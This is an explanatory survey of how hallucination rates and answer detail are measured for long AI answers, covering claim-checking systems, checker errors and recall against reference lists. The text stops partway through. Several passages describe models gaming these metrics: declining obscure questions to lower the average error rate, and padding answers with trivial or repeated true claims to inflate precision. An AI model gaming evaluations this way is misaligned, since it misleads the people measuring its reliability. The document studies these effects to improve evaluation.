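# Hallucination Rate and Answer Detail as Competing Goals in Evaluating Long AI Answers

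## What does it mean to check the facts in a long answer?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers sound equally fluent whether or not they are true. Researchers call a statement a hallucination if the model presents it as fact but it is false or no reliable source supports it. Hallucinations are easy to find when a question has a one-word answer, because an examiner can compare the word with an answer key. Many questions call for several paragraphs, and these usually have no answer key.

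Evaluators want long answers to be informative and contain few false statements, but these goals are hard to meet together. A model can always limit false statements by saying almost nothing, and it can provide more information by including everything it can generate, including errors.

### Why one mark is not enough

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that short biographies written by ChatGPT contained about 35 separate pieces of information on average, or 4.4 per sentence. If any error fails the whole text, a biography that is two-thirds right gets the same zero as one that is one-tenth right. Marking each sentence separately does not help much, because about 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia confirmed with information that it did not. Adding a third mark for "partly correct" is also unreliable, because people disagree about when it applies.

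A strict mark, which passes an answer only if every piece of information in it is right, is nearly useless for long answers. If a model gets each piece right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only about an even chance of writing 35 pieces without a mistake.

Evaluators therefore use a smaller unit, the claim, which is one factual statement they take from an answer and check on its own. Min and colleagues call it an "atomic fact".

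### The procedure, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how the Panama Canal came to be built, and the reply includes the sentence "It opened in 1914, ten years after the United States took over the work from a French company."

The evaluator, now usually another language model, first splits each sentence into separate claims. For example, it might list three claims from a sentence about the Panama Canal: the canal opened in 1914, the United States took over the work in 1904, and a French company had the work before that.

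Next, each claim has to make sense on its own. Nobody can look up "It opened in 1914", so the evaluator rewrites it as "The Panama Canal opened in 1914". *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The evaluator can't check the claim that Taylor Hackford directed "the film" without the film's title.

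The evaluator then looks for evidence for the claim, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or through a search engine. If the evidence confirms the claim, the claim is supported. Otherwise it is unsupported, which is a weaker verdict than "false". Min and colleagues chose this wording deliberately because they ask whether a source that readers trust backs the claim, not whether it is true in some absolute sense. Evidence can fail to support many claims without contradicting them. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people compare 320 claims from model answers with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so, which Song and colleagues also count as unsupported.

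The last step is to count the claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses T for the number of claims in an answer and S for the number that are supported. The answer's factual precision is S/T, and its hallucination rate is 1 − S/T.

These counts depend on how finely the evaluator splits the answer into claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million, as of 2026 and excluding the overseas departments. A system called RefChecker splits this sentence into three claims, while Song and colleagues' method keeps it as one. If only the year is wrong, RefChecker can still count two of the three claims as supported, while Song and colleagues' method counts none. A count of 34 supported claims is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which evaluator produced it.

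### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three systems from 2023 and 2024 set the pattern for this work, starting with FActScore. Min and colleagues selected 183 people from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. The people had many nationalities and professions and ranged from famous to obscure. The researchers asked each model for a biography with the prompt "Tell me a bio of [name]" and checked the result against English Wikipedia. Biographies suited the task because they consist of specific statements rather than opinions, and because Wikipedia covers people fairly well.

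In the original study, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the list of claims and human annotators corrected it. A second group labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which fetches Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true or false. A model's FActScore is the average factual precision of its answers, excluding prompts it declined to answer. Every claim has equal weight, whether it concerns a birthplace or a minor award.

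FActScore has no step for rewriting claims. It mostly doesn't need one because it checks each claim against the Wikipedia article on the person in question, but relying on that one article causes other errors. Zhao and colleagues point out that Hackford did direct *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore marks the claim as unsupported because Flaherty's article does not mention it.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) checks facts with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues published it in 2024 along with LongFact, a set of prompts that covers much more than biography. LongFact has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, according to *Beyond Precision* (2026), and *HalluLens* (2025) describes its two halves, one about concepts and the other about particular objects. GPT-4 wrote the prompts. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) used 250 of the object prompts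 and, like Wei and colleagues, added an instruction to prompts, beginning "Provide as many specific details and examples as possible". A cautious three-sentence reply doesn't follow that instruction, even if it is accurate.

After splitting an answer, SAFE rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, discards claims irrelevant to the question, and runs up to five searches on each remaining claim before judging it. Zhao and colleagues found that this process took almost 29 minutes and cost 49 cents per answer when the steps ran one after another. Search results also change, as *HalluLens* notes, which makes it hard to compare scores from different dates.

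The relevance filter is the disputed part of SAFE. Song and colleagues ran it on five texts and found that it removed 11% of 211 claims, and that more than half of the removed claims were relevant. For example, when a question asked what beautifully decorated castles had looked like inside, the filter removed the construction dates of a castle that the answer had given as an example. Five texts are a small sample, but Zhao and colleagues also dropped the filter from their own evaluator because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined.

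VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims, whereas FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in a text, including sentences that nobody could check. SAFE, for example, extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" from ordinary prose, and it turned a remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims. In VeriScore, a verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with whatever time, place or other detail is needed to identify it. This excludes advice, opinion and fiction. The extracting model receives the question and the sentence it is working on, along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can fill in names and dates without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and a model judges the claim against up to ten results.

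Three human raters compared the two methods' lists of claims and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The raters were told to favour lists with little uncheckable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce, so the result is stronger evidence that the design works than that the scores are right.

The same sequence of steps is still standard. Liu and colleagues (August 2026) call it the dominant approach to long texts and trace it to FActScore. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applied all three systems, and a newer one, to summaries. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test on LongFact and FActScore prompts in which one model listed the relevant claims and checked them on the web in batches of ten, marking each as true, false or unsure. Recent changes have more to do with reducing the number of searches. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted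 an average of 107 searches per answer for SAFE and 19 for VeriScore. They trained a single model to group related claims and reuse the evidence, which reduced the average to about three.

### Three quantities, three answers

Claim checking yields two numbers for an answer. The hallucination rate is the share of its checked claims that are not supported. The detail level is S, the number of supported claims. Neither number measures whether the answer was useful to the person who asked, so many evaluators add a measure of helpfulness, usually a score from a judge model that reads the question and answer together. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports factual precision, detail level and helpfulness, and explains that without the helpfulness measure a model might produce correct but irrelevant text.

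An invented example shows how the three can conflict. Three models answer the question about the Panama Canal, and the checker makes no mistakes, so a claim is "supported" exactly when it is true.

Answer A is three sentences long and gives the Panama Canal's location, builder and opening date. Answer B covers the canal's full history, from the failed French attempt and the diseases that killed the workers to Panama's independence and the building of the locks, but gets several dates and figures wrong. Answer C starts with a few lines on the canal, then goes off topic to discuss container shipping, Central American wildlife and canals in other countries.

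| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| Supported claims (detail level) | 5 | 34 | 57 |
| Unsupported claims | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Factual precision | 100% | 85% | 95% |
| Hallucination rate | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| On the topic? | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |

A reader who wanted to know how the canal came to be built would probably choose B. But B has the worst hallucination rate of the three, and it ranks a distant second to C on detail. A has the best hallucination rate.

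Any formula that rewards both precision and the number of supported claims will rank C above B, whatever its weights, because C scores higher on both. Only a measure that takes the question into account could rank B above C. B makes 29 more true claims than A but also six false ones, so which of the two is better depends on the reader. Someone who needs only the opening date is better off with A. A helpfulness score might well favour B, but a judge who does not check the facts will not notice the six errors.

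Min and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had about the same factual precision, although GPT-4's biographies contained 61 claims on average and ChatGPT's 37. They also include a short biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They warn that precision alone can favour a model that writes less or often declines to answer, so they recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the precision score.

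Answers like C exist too, at least among small models. Amatya and colleagues compared several training methods on one 8-billion-parameter model and found that removing irrelevant claims lowered factual precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. They criticise FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore for crediting true statements that have no bearing on the question. The criticism applies better to VeriScore and the automatic version of FActScore than to SAFE, which has a much-criticised filter meant to catch these claims. It does not apply to the human version of FActScore. ChatGPT's published score of 58.3% can be reproduced only if irrelevant claims are included in the total but not counted as supported, so in that study an irrelevant claim lowered a model's score as much as a false one.

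### Earlier work on the same tension

The conflict between avoiding false statements and giving detail is older than claim checking. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, most of them one sentence long, designed to elicit popular misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question is therefore perfectly truthful, so the benchmark also scores whether answers are informative. The paper loosely compares the two scores to precision and recall (how much of what should be there is there). The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The figures for the human participant were 94% and 87%.

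Psychologists studied this problem in people long before. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster argued that people estimating an unknown quantity must trade accuracy against informativeness, since a wider range is more likely to be right but less informative. In one of their experiments, described in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), participants saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, along with the correct figure, 159. Although only the wide range contained the correct figure, 90% preferred the narrow one. Yaniv and Foster add that listeners can see at once how informative an estimate is but often learn only later how accurate it was, which gives speakers a reason to sound precise.

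In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models and argue that the right balance depends on the use, with medical and legal answers calling for more caution than brainstorming. The parallel is not exact, because Yaniv and Foster's judges varied the width of a single estimate, whereas claim counts measure how many statements an answer makes. For example, a model with low confidence in the exact date can write that the canal opened "in the early twentieth century". This claim is safer but less useful than "1914", yet either one adds one to the detail level.

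## How is a hallucination rate calculated?

Evaluators also publish error rates other than the claim-level hallucination rate used so far, sometimes under the same name. The same answers can do well on one rate and badly on another.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (claim level) | unsupported claims ÷ all checked claims |
| Response-level error rate | answers with at least one false claim ÷ all answers |
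| Major-error rate | answers with at least one major error ÷ all answers |
| Fully supported share (higher is better) | answers in which every sentence is supported ÷ all answers |
| Hallucination rate for short questions | wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly |

The three answers about the Panama Canal had claim-level rates of 0% (A), 15% (B) and 5% (C). An answer fails at the response level if it contains any error, so A passes and B and C fail. If one model had written all three, its response-level error rate would be 67%. B would still fail if five of its six mistakes were corrected.

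A major-error rate reduces this effect by ignoring small errors, but someone has to decide which errors are major. B might pass if its only mistakes are dates that are off by a year, but it would probably fail if it credited the wrong country with finishing the canal. The choice of rate noticeably changes the results. When OpenAI compared two of its models on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, the newer model's claim-level rate was 26% lower, while its share of answers with a major error was 44% lower.

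Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, applies a stricter rule to 120 legal tasks from the software company Harvey. A single "material" hallucination reduces a task's score to zero, while minor ones do not affect it. One judge model lists possible false statements, and another checks each one and can dismiss it or change its severity.

The fully supported share and the response-level error rate need not add up to 100%, because an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. If an answer contains no false claims but includes a true claim that no source confirms, it counts toward neither figure.

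### Longer answers fail more often

If each claim in an answer is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 2%, this probability is 9.6% for 5 claims, 63.6% for 50 and 86.7% for 100. The expected claim-level rate is 2% in all three cases.

A more accurate model can therefore look worse. If a second model writes 50 claims per answer and gets only 1% of them wrong, 39.5% of its answers contain an error, compared with 9.6% for the model that writes 5 claims and gets 2% wrong. To match 9.6% at the same length, the second model would have to reduce its errors to about 0.2% of claims, which is much harder than writing shorter answers.

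Real errors are not fully independent. The dependence within an answer seems weak. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between the correctness of neighbouring claims, and almost none between claims further apart. Differences between topics could matter more. Suppose half of a model's 50-claim answers are on easy topics and contain no errors, while the other half have a 4% error rate. The average error rate is still 2%, but only 43.5% of answers contain an error, not the 63.6% given by the formula. The formula is therefore more useful for showing the direction of the length effect than for predicting a particular model's score.

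### Short questions and AA-Omniscience

With short questions, length hardly matters, but there is still a choice of denominator. The best-known example is AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge from Artificial Analysis. The models cannot search the web, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, illustrate the four possible grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is

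incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The formula leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often a user receives a wrong answer. Partially correct answers count only in the denominator, so rounding to "25" lowers the rate as much as declining to answer.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, and omits those that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with older ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model gets about 12% of questions wrong. Dividing that 12% by the 21% it does not get right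 gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, give or take a few points for rounding. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates, at 4% each, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, so a low rate does not show that a model knows much.

A low hallucination rate does not show that a model's answers are trustworthy. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, for a hallucination rate of 26%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and about 31% incorrectly, for a hallucination rate of about 49%. But among the answers that were either right or wrong, 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 46% of Opus's, so Opus was the better choice for someone who reads the answers without checking them. Jackson and colleagues suggest using models like Haiku with search tools, where it helps if a model can identify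 what it needs to look up.

OpenAI uses another denominator. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and equates the rate of hallucination with wrong answers divided by all questions. One model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. An older model, o4-mini, declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The same results give three different comparisons:

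| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| questions attempted | 54% | 76% |

The newer model does better on all three, but its advantage ranges from threefold to fairly modest. When it did answer, it was still wrong more often than right.

Artificial Analysis' formula helps separate a model's tendency to guess from its knowledge. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% to 51% between two OpenAI models with no loss of accuracy. But the formula also gives a perfect 0% to a model that declines every question. Such a model's net score of 0 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 results. The most cautious of those models still attempted 42% of the questions. In its overall ranking, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice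 as much weight as a low hallucination rate.

### Refusals, "unsure" verdicts and averages

A refusal contains no claims, so its claim-level hallucination rate is undefined. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies, 70 of well-known people with 10% of claims unsupported and 30 of obscure people with 50% unsupported. Its average is 22%. If it declines the 30 requests about obscure people, its average falls to 10% without any improvement in the other 70 biographies. The average falls to 7% if the evaluator counts each refusal as an answer without errors.

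Some evaluators give refusals their own score. In *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a model must write a short description of a person or thing that includes three particular facts, each worth one point. A refusal earns one point, and a description that does not match its subject earns none. A missing fact counts as incorrect, whereas a claim-level rate does not penalize omissions. In the legal test, Artificial Analysis excludes abandoned tasks from its count of hallucinations per task but gives them zero for quality, so a model cannot gain overall by giving up.

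A statement such as "I could not find reliable information on this" is a factual claim that may be false, so the grader also needs a rule for statements about a lack of information. When a model has no web access, OpenAI tells its grader not to count such statements as errors even if they are false, so that admitting ignorance does not raise the rate.

How the evaluator treats uncertain verdicts can matter even more. Song and colleagues' comparison with Google results gives a hallucination rate of about 45% if contradicted and inconclusive claims both count as hallucinations, less than 3% if only contradicted claims do, and about 5% if inconclusive claims are excluded from the calculation. OpenAI's grader can also answer "unsure", so its results depend on the same choice.

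Finally, evaluators can either calculate a rate for each answer and take the mean, or pool the claims from all answers and calculate a single rate. For the three Panama Canal answers, the mean is (0% + 15% + 5%) ÷ 3, or 6.7%, while pooling gives 9 unsupported claims out of 105, or 8.6%. Pooling gives C twelve times as much weight as A because C has twelve times as many claims. The mean describes a typical answer, and the pooled rate describes a typical claim. If a model makes most of its mistakes in its longest answers, it will look better under the mean. An answer can also lower either figure by repeating its safest claims, so OpenAI tells its grader to list a repeated claim only once.

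### How often are the checkers right?

All the claim-level figures depend on a program that classifies each claim as supported or not. Zhao and colleagues tested three such programs on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each claim, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer. FActScore matched that verdict on 70.0% of the claims, SAFE on 84.5%, and the researchers' own system, BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), on 89.3%.

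BAFE first compares a claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page does not support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to stand alone and runs a single Google search. This costs about a seventh as much as SAFE, but three times as much as FActScore. Zhao and colleagues blame FActScore's low score mainly on its reliance on one Wikipedia page. SAFE runs more searches than BAFE but does worse. They think this is because search results are short extracts that often lack context, and repeated searches bring up duplicates and distracting material.

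The gap between FActScore and the other two is too large to be chance. BAFE's lead over SAFE is less certain to hold in general, because its developers ran the test and used biographies, which Wikipedia covers well. They acknowledge that BAFE may lack sources for specialised topics such as scientific research.

Agreement rates can also give too favourable an impression. If 90% of the claims in a test are true, a checker that approves everything agrees with the correct answers 90% of the time. It helps to separate the two kinds of mistake. Let *h* be the true share of false claims, *r* the share of true claims that the checker rejects, and *m* the share of false claims that it accepts. The measured hallucination rate is then

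*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*r*.

A checker might reject 5% of true claims and accept 20% of false ones. If 20% of a model's claims are false, the two kinds of mistake cancel out and the measured rate is also 20%. If only 2% are false, the measured rate is 6.5%, and three-quarters of the claims marked as unsupported are true. Yet the checker judges almost 95% of that model's claims correctly, a higher accuracy than any of the three systems achieved. So as models improve, their measured hallucination rates increasingly reflect the checker's mistakes. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) examines checkers of long medical answers. It scores each step of the checkers' reasoning separately because overall accuracy is not enough to establish trust in high-stakes settings.

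OpenAI had people independently judge claims that its GPT-5 grader had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did, and took this as a reason to trust the grader.

Human labels are also unreliable, which gives this reading some support. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), two annotators re-examined a sample of cases in which a system had disagreed with the official label. Both judged that 38% of these supposed errors were labelling mistakes or debatable. If the same were true of OpenAI's disagreements, its grader would be clearly wrong about 15% or 16% of claims, not 25%. That would still be a lot for measuring error rates of a few per cent. OpenAI was also inspecting its own grader, and it did not publish how often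 each side was right. A grader that reports more errors than people do may be more thorough, or it may be rejecting true claims.

Better human labels are expensive. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a set of 1,913 claims from AI answers that people labelled at about $7.50 per claim. At that rate, labelling an answer as long as B would cost about $300. Two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three labels matched for 94% of them. But the extra annotators received the passage behind the original verdict, so this tests whether people read the same evidence the same way, not whether they would find the same evidence.

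### Why obscure true claims count against detailed answers

A checker probably rejects true claims more often when they are obscure. Thousands of web pages give the year the Panama Canal opened, but the name of an engineer who worked on one of its locks may appear only in a book or an archive. If the checker rejected true claims at the same rate in every answer, its mistakes would make models harder to compare but would not favour short answers.

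Suppose 20 of B's 34 true claims are obscure, and the checker fails to confirm four of them. It marks those four true claims as unsupported, which raises B's hallucination rate from 15% to 25% and lowers its detail level from 34 to 30. A's rate remains 0% because all five of its claims are easy to confirm.

*Peerify* (2026), a test of systems that check claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, includes a manual analysis of 150 errors, 30 from each of five systems. In 36% of them, the search had not found the passage that supported the claim. In most of the others, the system found the right passage and matched it to the claim, but downgraded the verdict because a detail such as an exact count or a numerical threshold was not there word for word. Such details make an answer specific, so a vaguer version of the same claim might have passed.

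Better searching would solve only part of the problem. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), one system gave the wrong verdict on 78 of 293 claims, and in 56 of those cases it had the complete evidence. The system searched a collection built around evidence that human annotators had selected, so failed searches were probably rarer than they would be on the open web. When the system had sufficient evidence, its most common mistake was to leave the claim undecided. If an evaluator counts undecided claims as unsupported, this mistake would raise the hallucination rate of the model under test.

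*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* combined its annotators' labels in a way that offers one possible remedy. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and another found too little to decide, the verdict with evidence took precedence. This protects a true claim as long as one annotator finds the source.

These studies point to a likely bias against detailed answers, but they do not measure its size. To do that, researchers would need to take short and detailed answers to the same questions, have experts check the claims that the program rejected, and compare how many of those claims were true between the short and detailed answers.

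## How is the detail of an answer measured?

Word count is the crudest measure of detail. It is easy to calculate, but it counts false statements as detail, and Zhao and colleagues found that longer answers have lower factual precision.

A model can also raise its word count by repeating itself. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model, gemma-2b, with FactAlign, a method for making answers more factual. The average answer shrank by 16%, from 705 to 593 words, and the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. Claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, so the average answer contained roughly 59 claims, up about 9% from 54, even though it was less detailed by word count.

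### Counting claims

A claim count excludes empty words but includes false claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measures "detail" this way, as the average number of claims, right or wrong, in answers that are not refusals. In one experiment, Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote biographies averaging 63.1 claims, of which the evidence supported 29.6%. After training meant to reduce errors, it averaged 10.5 claims, with 76.6% supported. By claim count, the model lost 83% of its detail. Multiplying the averages gives about 19 supported claims before training and 8 after, a loss of 57%. About four-fifths of the lost claims were unsupported.

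The word "informativeness" causes the same confusion. Gong and colleagues define it in their introduction as the number of verified statements divided by the length of the answer, but in their section on metrics as the total number of factual statements, "whether correct or not". The first definition measures density, so a three-sentence answer can score higher than a full page. Under the second, a model can score higher by adding false statements.

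The choice of extraction program can more than double a claim count. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compared several extractors and, after removing faulty claims, counted 7,158 from VeriScore, 15,020 from SAFE and 16,263 from a method called DnD. Part of this gap is deliberate, because VeriScore skips claims that can't be checked. Repeated runs of the same extractor can also differ. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers produced identical lists of claims.

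### Counting supported claims

The detail level counts only supported claims, so false statements cannot raise it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* rejects the common alternative of dividing the number of supported claims by a constant K, because different questions call for different numbers of facts.

The number of supported claims still depends on the evidence used to check them. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies with a web search and then again with only the Wikipedia article on each person. The article passages supported two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. At that rate, an answer with 12 claims supported by the web search would have about five supported by Wikipedia alone.

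Badly extracted claims can also inflate the count. In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four people examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from model answers. About 13% of the claims were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim mentioned only the fall. When people restored the missing context in a second set of answers, about a quarter of the revised claims received a different verdict, and the number of supported claims dropped sharply.

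Irrelevant claims also inflate the count of supported claims. Amatya and colleagues used a judge model to remove them from the answers of an untrained 8-billion-parameter model. This lowered the average number of supported claims from 12.0 to 10.6 for biographies and from 19.9 to 15.9 for general factual questions. The true reduction is probably smaller, because when two of the researchers checked the judge's decisions, it was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Perhaps two of the four claims removed from a typical general answer were irrelevant.

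### Padding with trivial and repeated claims

A claim can be true and relevant but uninformative. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how far a model can exploit such claims. They wrote a few empty or repetitive biographies, had Mistral-7B produce more in the same style, and trained both Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the results. The table shows the factual precision of the biographies with and without the researchers' filter, Core.

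| Biographies from | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to be uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to be uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, an uninformative GPT-2 easily outscored a normal Mistral-7B on precision. Repetition did not raise GPT-2's score, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before repeating it can help. Padding also raises the detail level, because ten paraphrases of one true claim add ten to the count if the extractor lists them separately.

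Core works between extraction and checking. It starts with statements that are true of almost anyone who has a biography, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous. A second model then estimates the probability *P* that a claim is true, given such a statement, and the claim receives the weight

*w* = −log *P*.

With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 98% has a weight of 0.02, and one with a probability of 5% has a weight of 3.0. Core then selects the claims that give the highest total weight, provided that no selected claim implies another. It also drops claims that follow from the obvious statements.

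In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an extractor can turn one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into four claims: that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, that he was the Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot. Each claim implies the next, so Core keeps only one, normally the most specific. If the year were wrong, the sentence would then get no credit, whereas it would get three-quarters if all four claims counted.

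The filter also lowers the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, with SAFE as the checker, the normal Mistral-7B's score fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. This suggests that easy claims account for part of the precision of ordinary answers.

Jiang and colleagues use Core to correct precision, but an evaluator could also measure detail by counting the supported claims that Core selects. This count would be much harder to inflate with repetition, though other kinds of padding could still raise it. For example, a digression on Central American wildlife in an answer about the Panama Canal is neither obvious nor repetitive, so Core would remove it only with its optional relevance check.

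Empty claims can also appear when nobody is trying to manipulate a score. Two annotators for *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* rated 100 biographies from the retrained Mistral-7B for detail alone, on a scale from 0 to 2. Both gave the top score to just 37%. One biography that scored zero reads, "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." An extractor could find two supported claims in it.

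### Recall against a list of facts

All the measures so far start from what the answer contains. Recall starts from what it should contain:

recall = facts on a reference list that the answer covers ÷ all facts on the list.

Scoring against a list of facts about how the Panama Canal came to be built could correct the ranking of the three answers. Answer C has the most supported claims, but only its opening lines would earn credit. Repeating a fact would not raise an answer's score, and adding a trivial fact would raise it only if that fact were on the list.

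Listing the facts an answer should include is difficult because an open question has no complete set of relevant facts. Two good biographies of the same person, for example, can overlap surprisingly little. Liu, Zhang and colleagues took some of the questions for their benchmark, FactRBench, from FactBench, a collection of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. To avoid the hardest cases, they removed questions with many legitimate answers, such as a request for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo, and kept the other 649. The results therefore apply only to questions where a fairly complete list seemed possible.

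These 649 questions had no human-written answers. The researchers asked four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1-405B) to answer them, extracted the claims, and kept those that web evidence supported. Each model's answer contributed about 71 facts on average.

Another 447 questions came from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, where moderators expect answers based on evidence. Each question had at least two answers that were 70 words or longer and had more than 35 upvotes. The facts in these answers, about 64 per answer, formed the reference list. Using questions posted after January 2024 was meant to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers in training.

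The researchers extracted the facts with their own method, VeriFact. It starts with the claims that SAFE extracts. Three models then flag any claim that lacks context and any causal or temporal link that the extractor missed. One model's flag is enough, because a false alarm does little harm. A model then rewrites the claim or adds the missing one. On a test set of difficult answers, VeriFact captured 87% of the facts that human annotators wrote down, compared with 78% for SAFE.

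The benchmark covers twelve models, including these five:

| Model | Precision, all questions | Recall, model-written lists | Recall, human-written lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.0% | 70.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.8% | 62.8% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-123B | 82.2% | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 63.0% | 54.3% | 12.7% |

The first four models have nearly the same precision, but their recall on the model-written lists differs by up to 14 points.

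The gap between the last two columns is much larger. GPT-4o wrote about a quarter of the facts on the lists used to grade it, which explains little of the gap, since Mistral-123B wrote none of them and still scored 67%. Llama 3.1-405B wrote more than a quarter and scored 68%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues think the gap arises because human answers are more diverse. If so, high recall on a model-written list partly means that a model mentions the same facts as other models. The two groups of questions also differ, so who wrote the lists may not explain the whole gap.

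Even with a well-made list, recall can be too high for an answer that doesn't address the question. When asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1-70B wrote that English is widely used but has no official status at the federal level, and gave no reason. Every claim was supported, and recall was still 34%.

### Deciding whether an answer covers a fact

The evaluator must then decide which facts on the list appear in the answer. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) counts a fact as covered if the answer states or implies it, in one claim or in several taken together.

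Comparing words is an unreliable way to match facts. In an example from the paper, the reference list names the film director Federico Fellini, but a word match misses him because the answer calls him "Il Maestro". It also accepts "Bergman Jr." as a match for Ingmar Bergman, although they are different people. Giving a judge model both complete lists in a single prompt causes other errors. The judge links facts that merely share a topic and sometimes matches a reference fact to itself instead of to anything in the answer.

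LongRecall checks which facts from a reference text appear in an answer. It first splits both texts into facts that make sense on their own. For each reference fact, it finds the claims in the answer with the most similar wording, and a language model checks whether any of them, alone or combined, imply the fact. For example, a claim that Christopher Nolan is a filmmaker does not imply that he directed *Inception*. If the claims don't imply the fact, LongRecall uses numerical representations of the text to find claims with similar meaning, and the model checks those. A fact that fails both rounds counts as missing.

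Ardestani and colleagues tested the matchers on 900 cases sampled from each of three datasets. The table covers two of these datasets: QAMPARI, where questions ask for lists of items, and ExpertQA, where the reference answers are specialist paragraphs.

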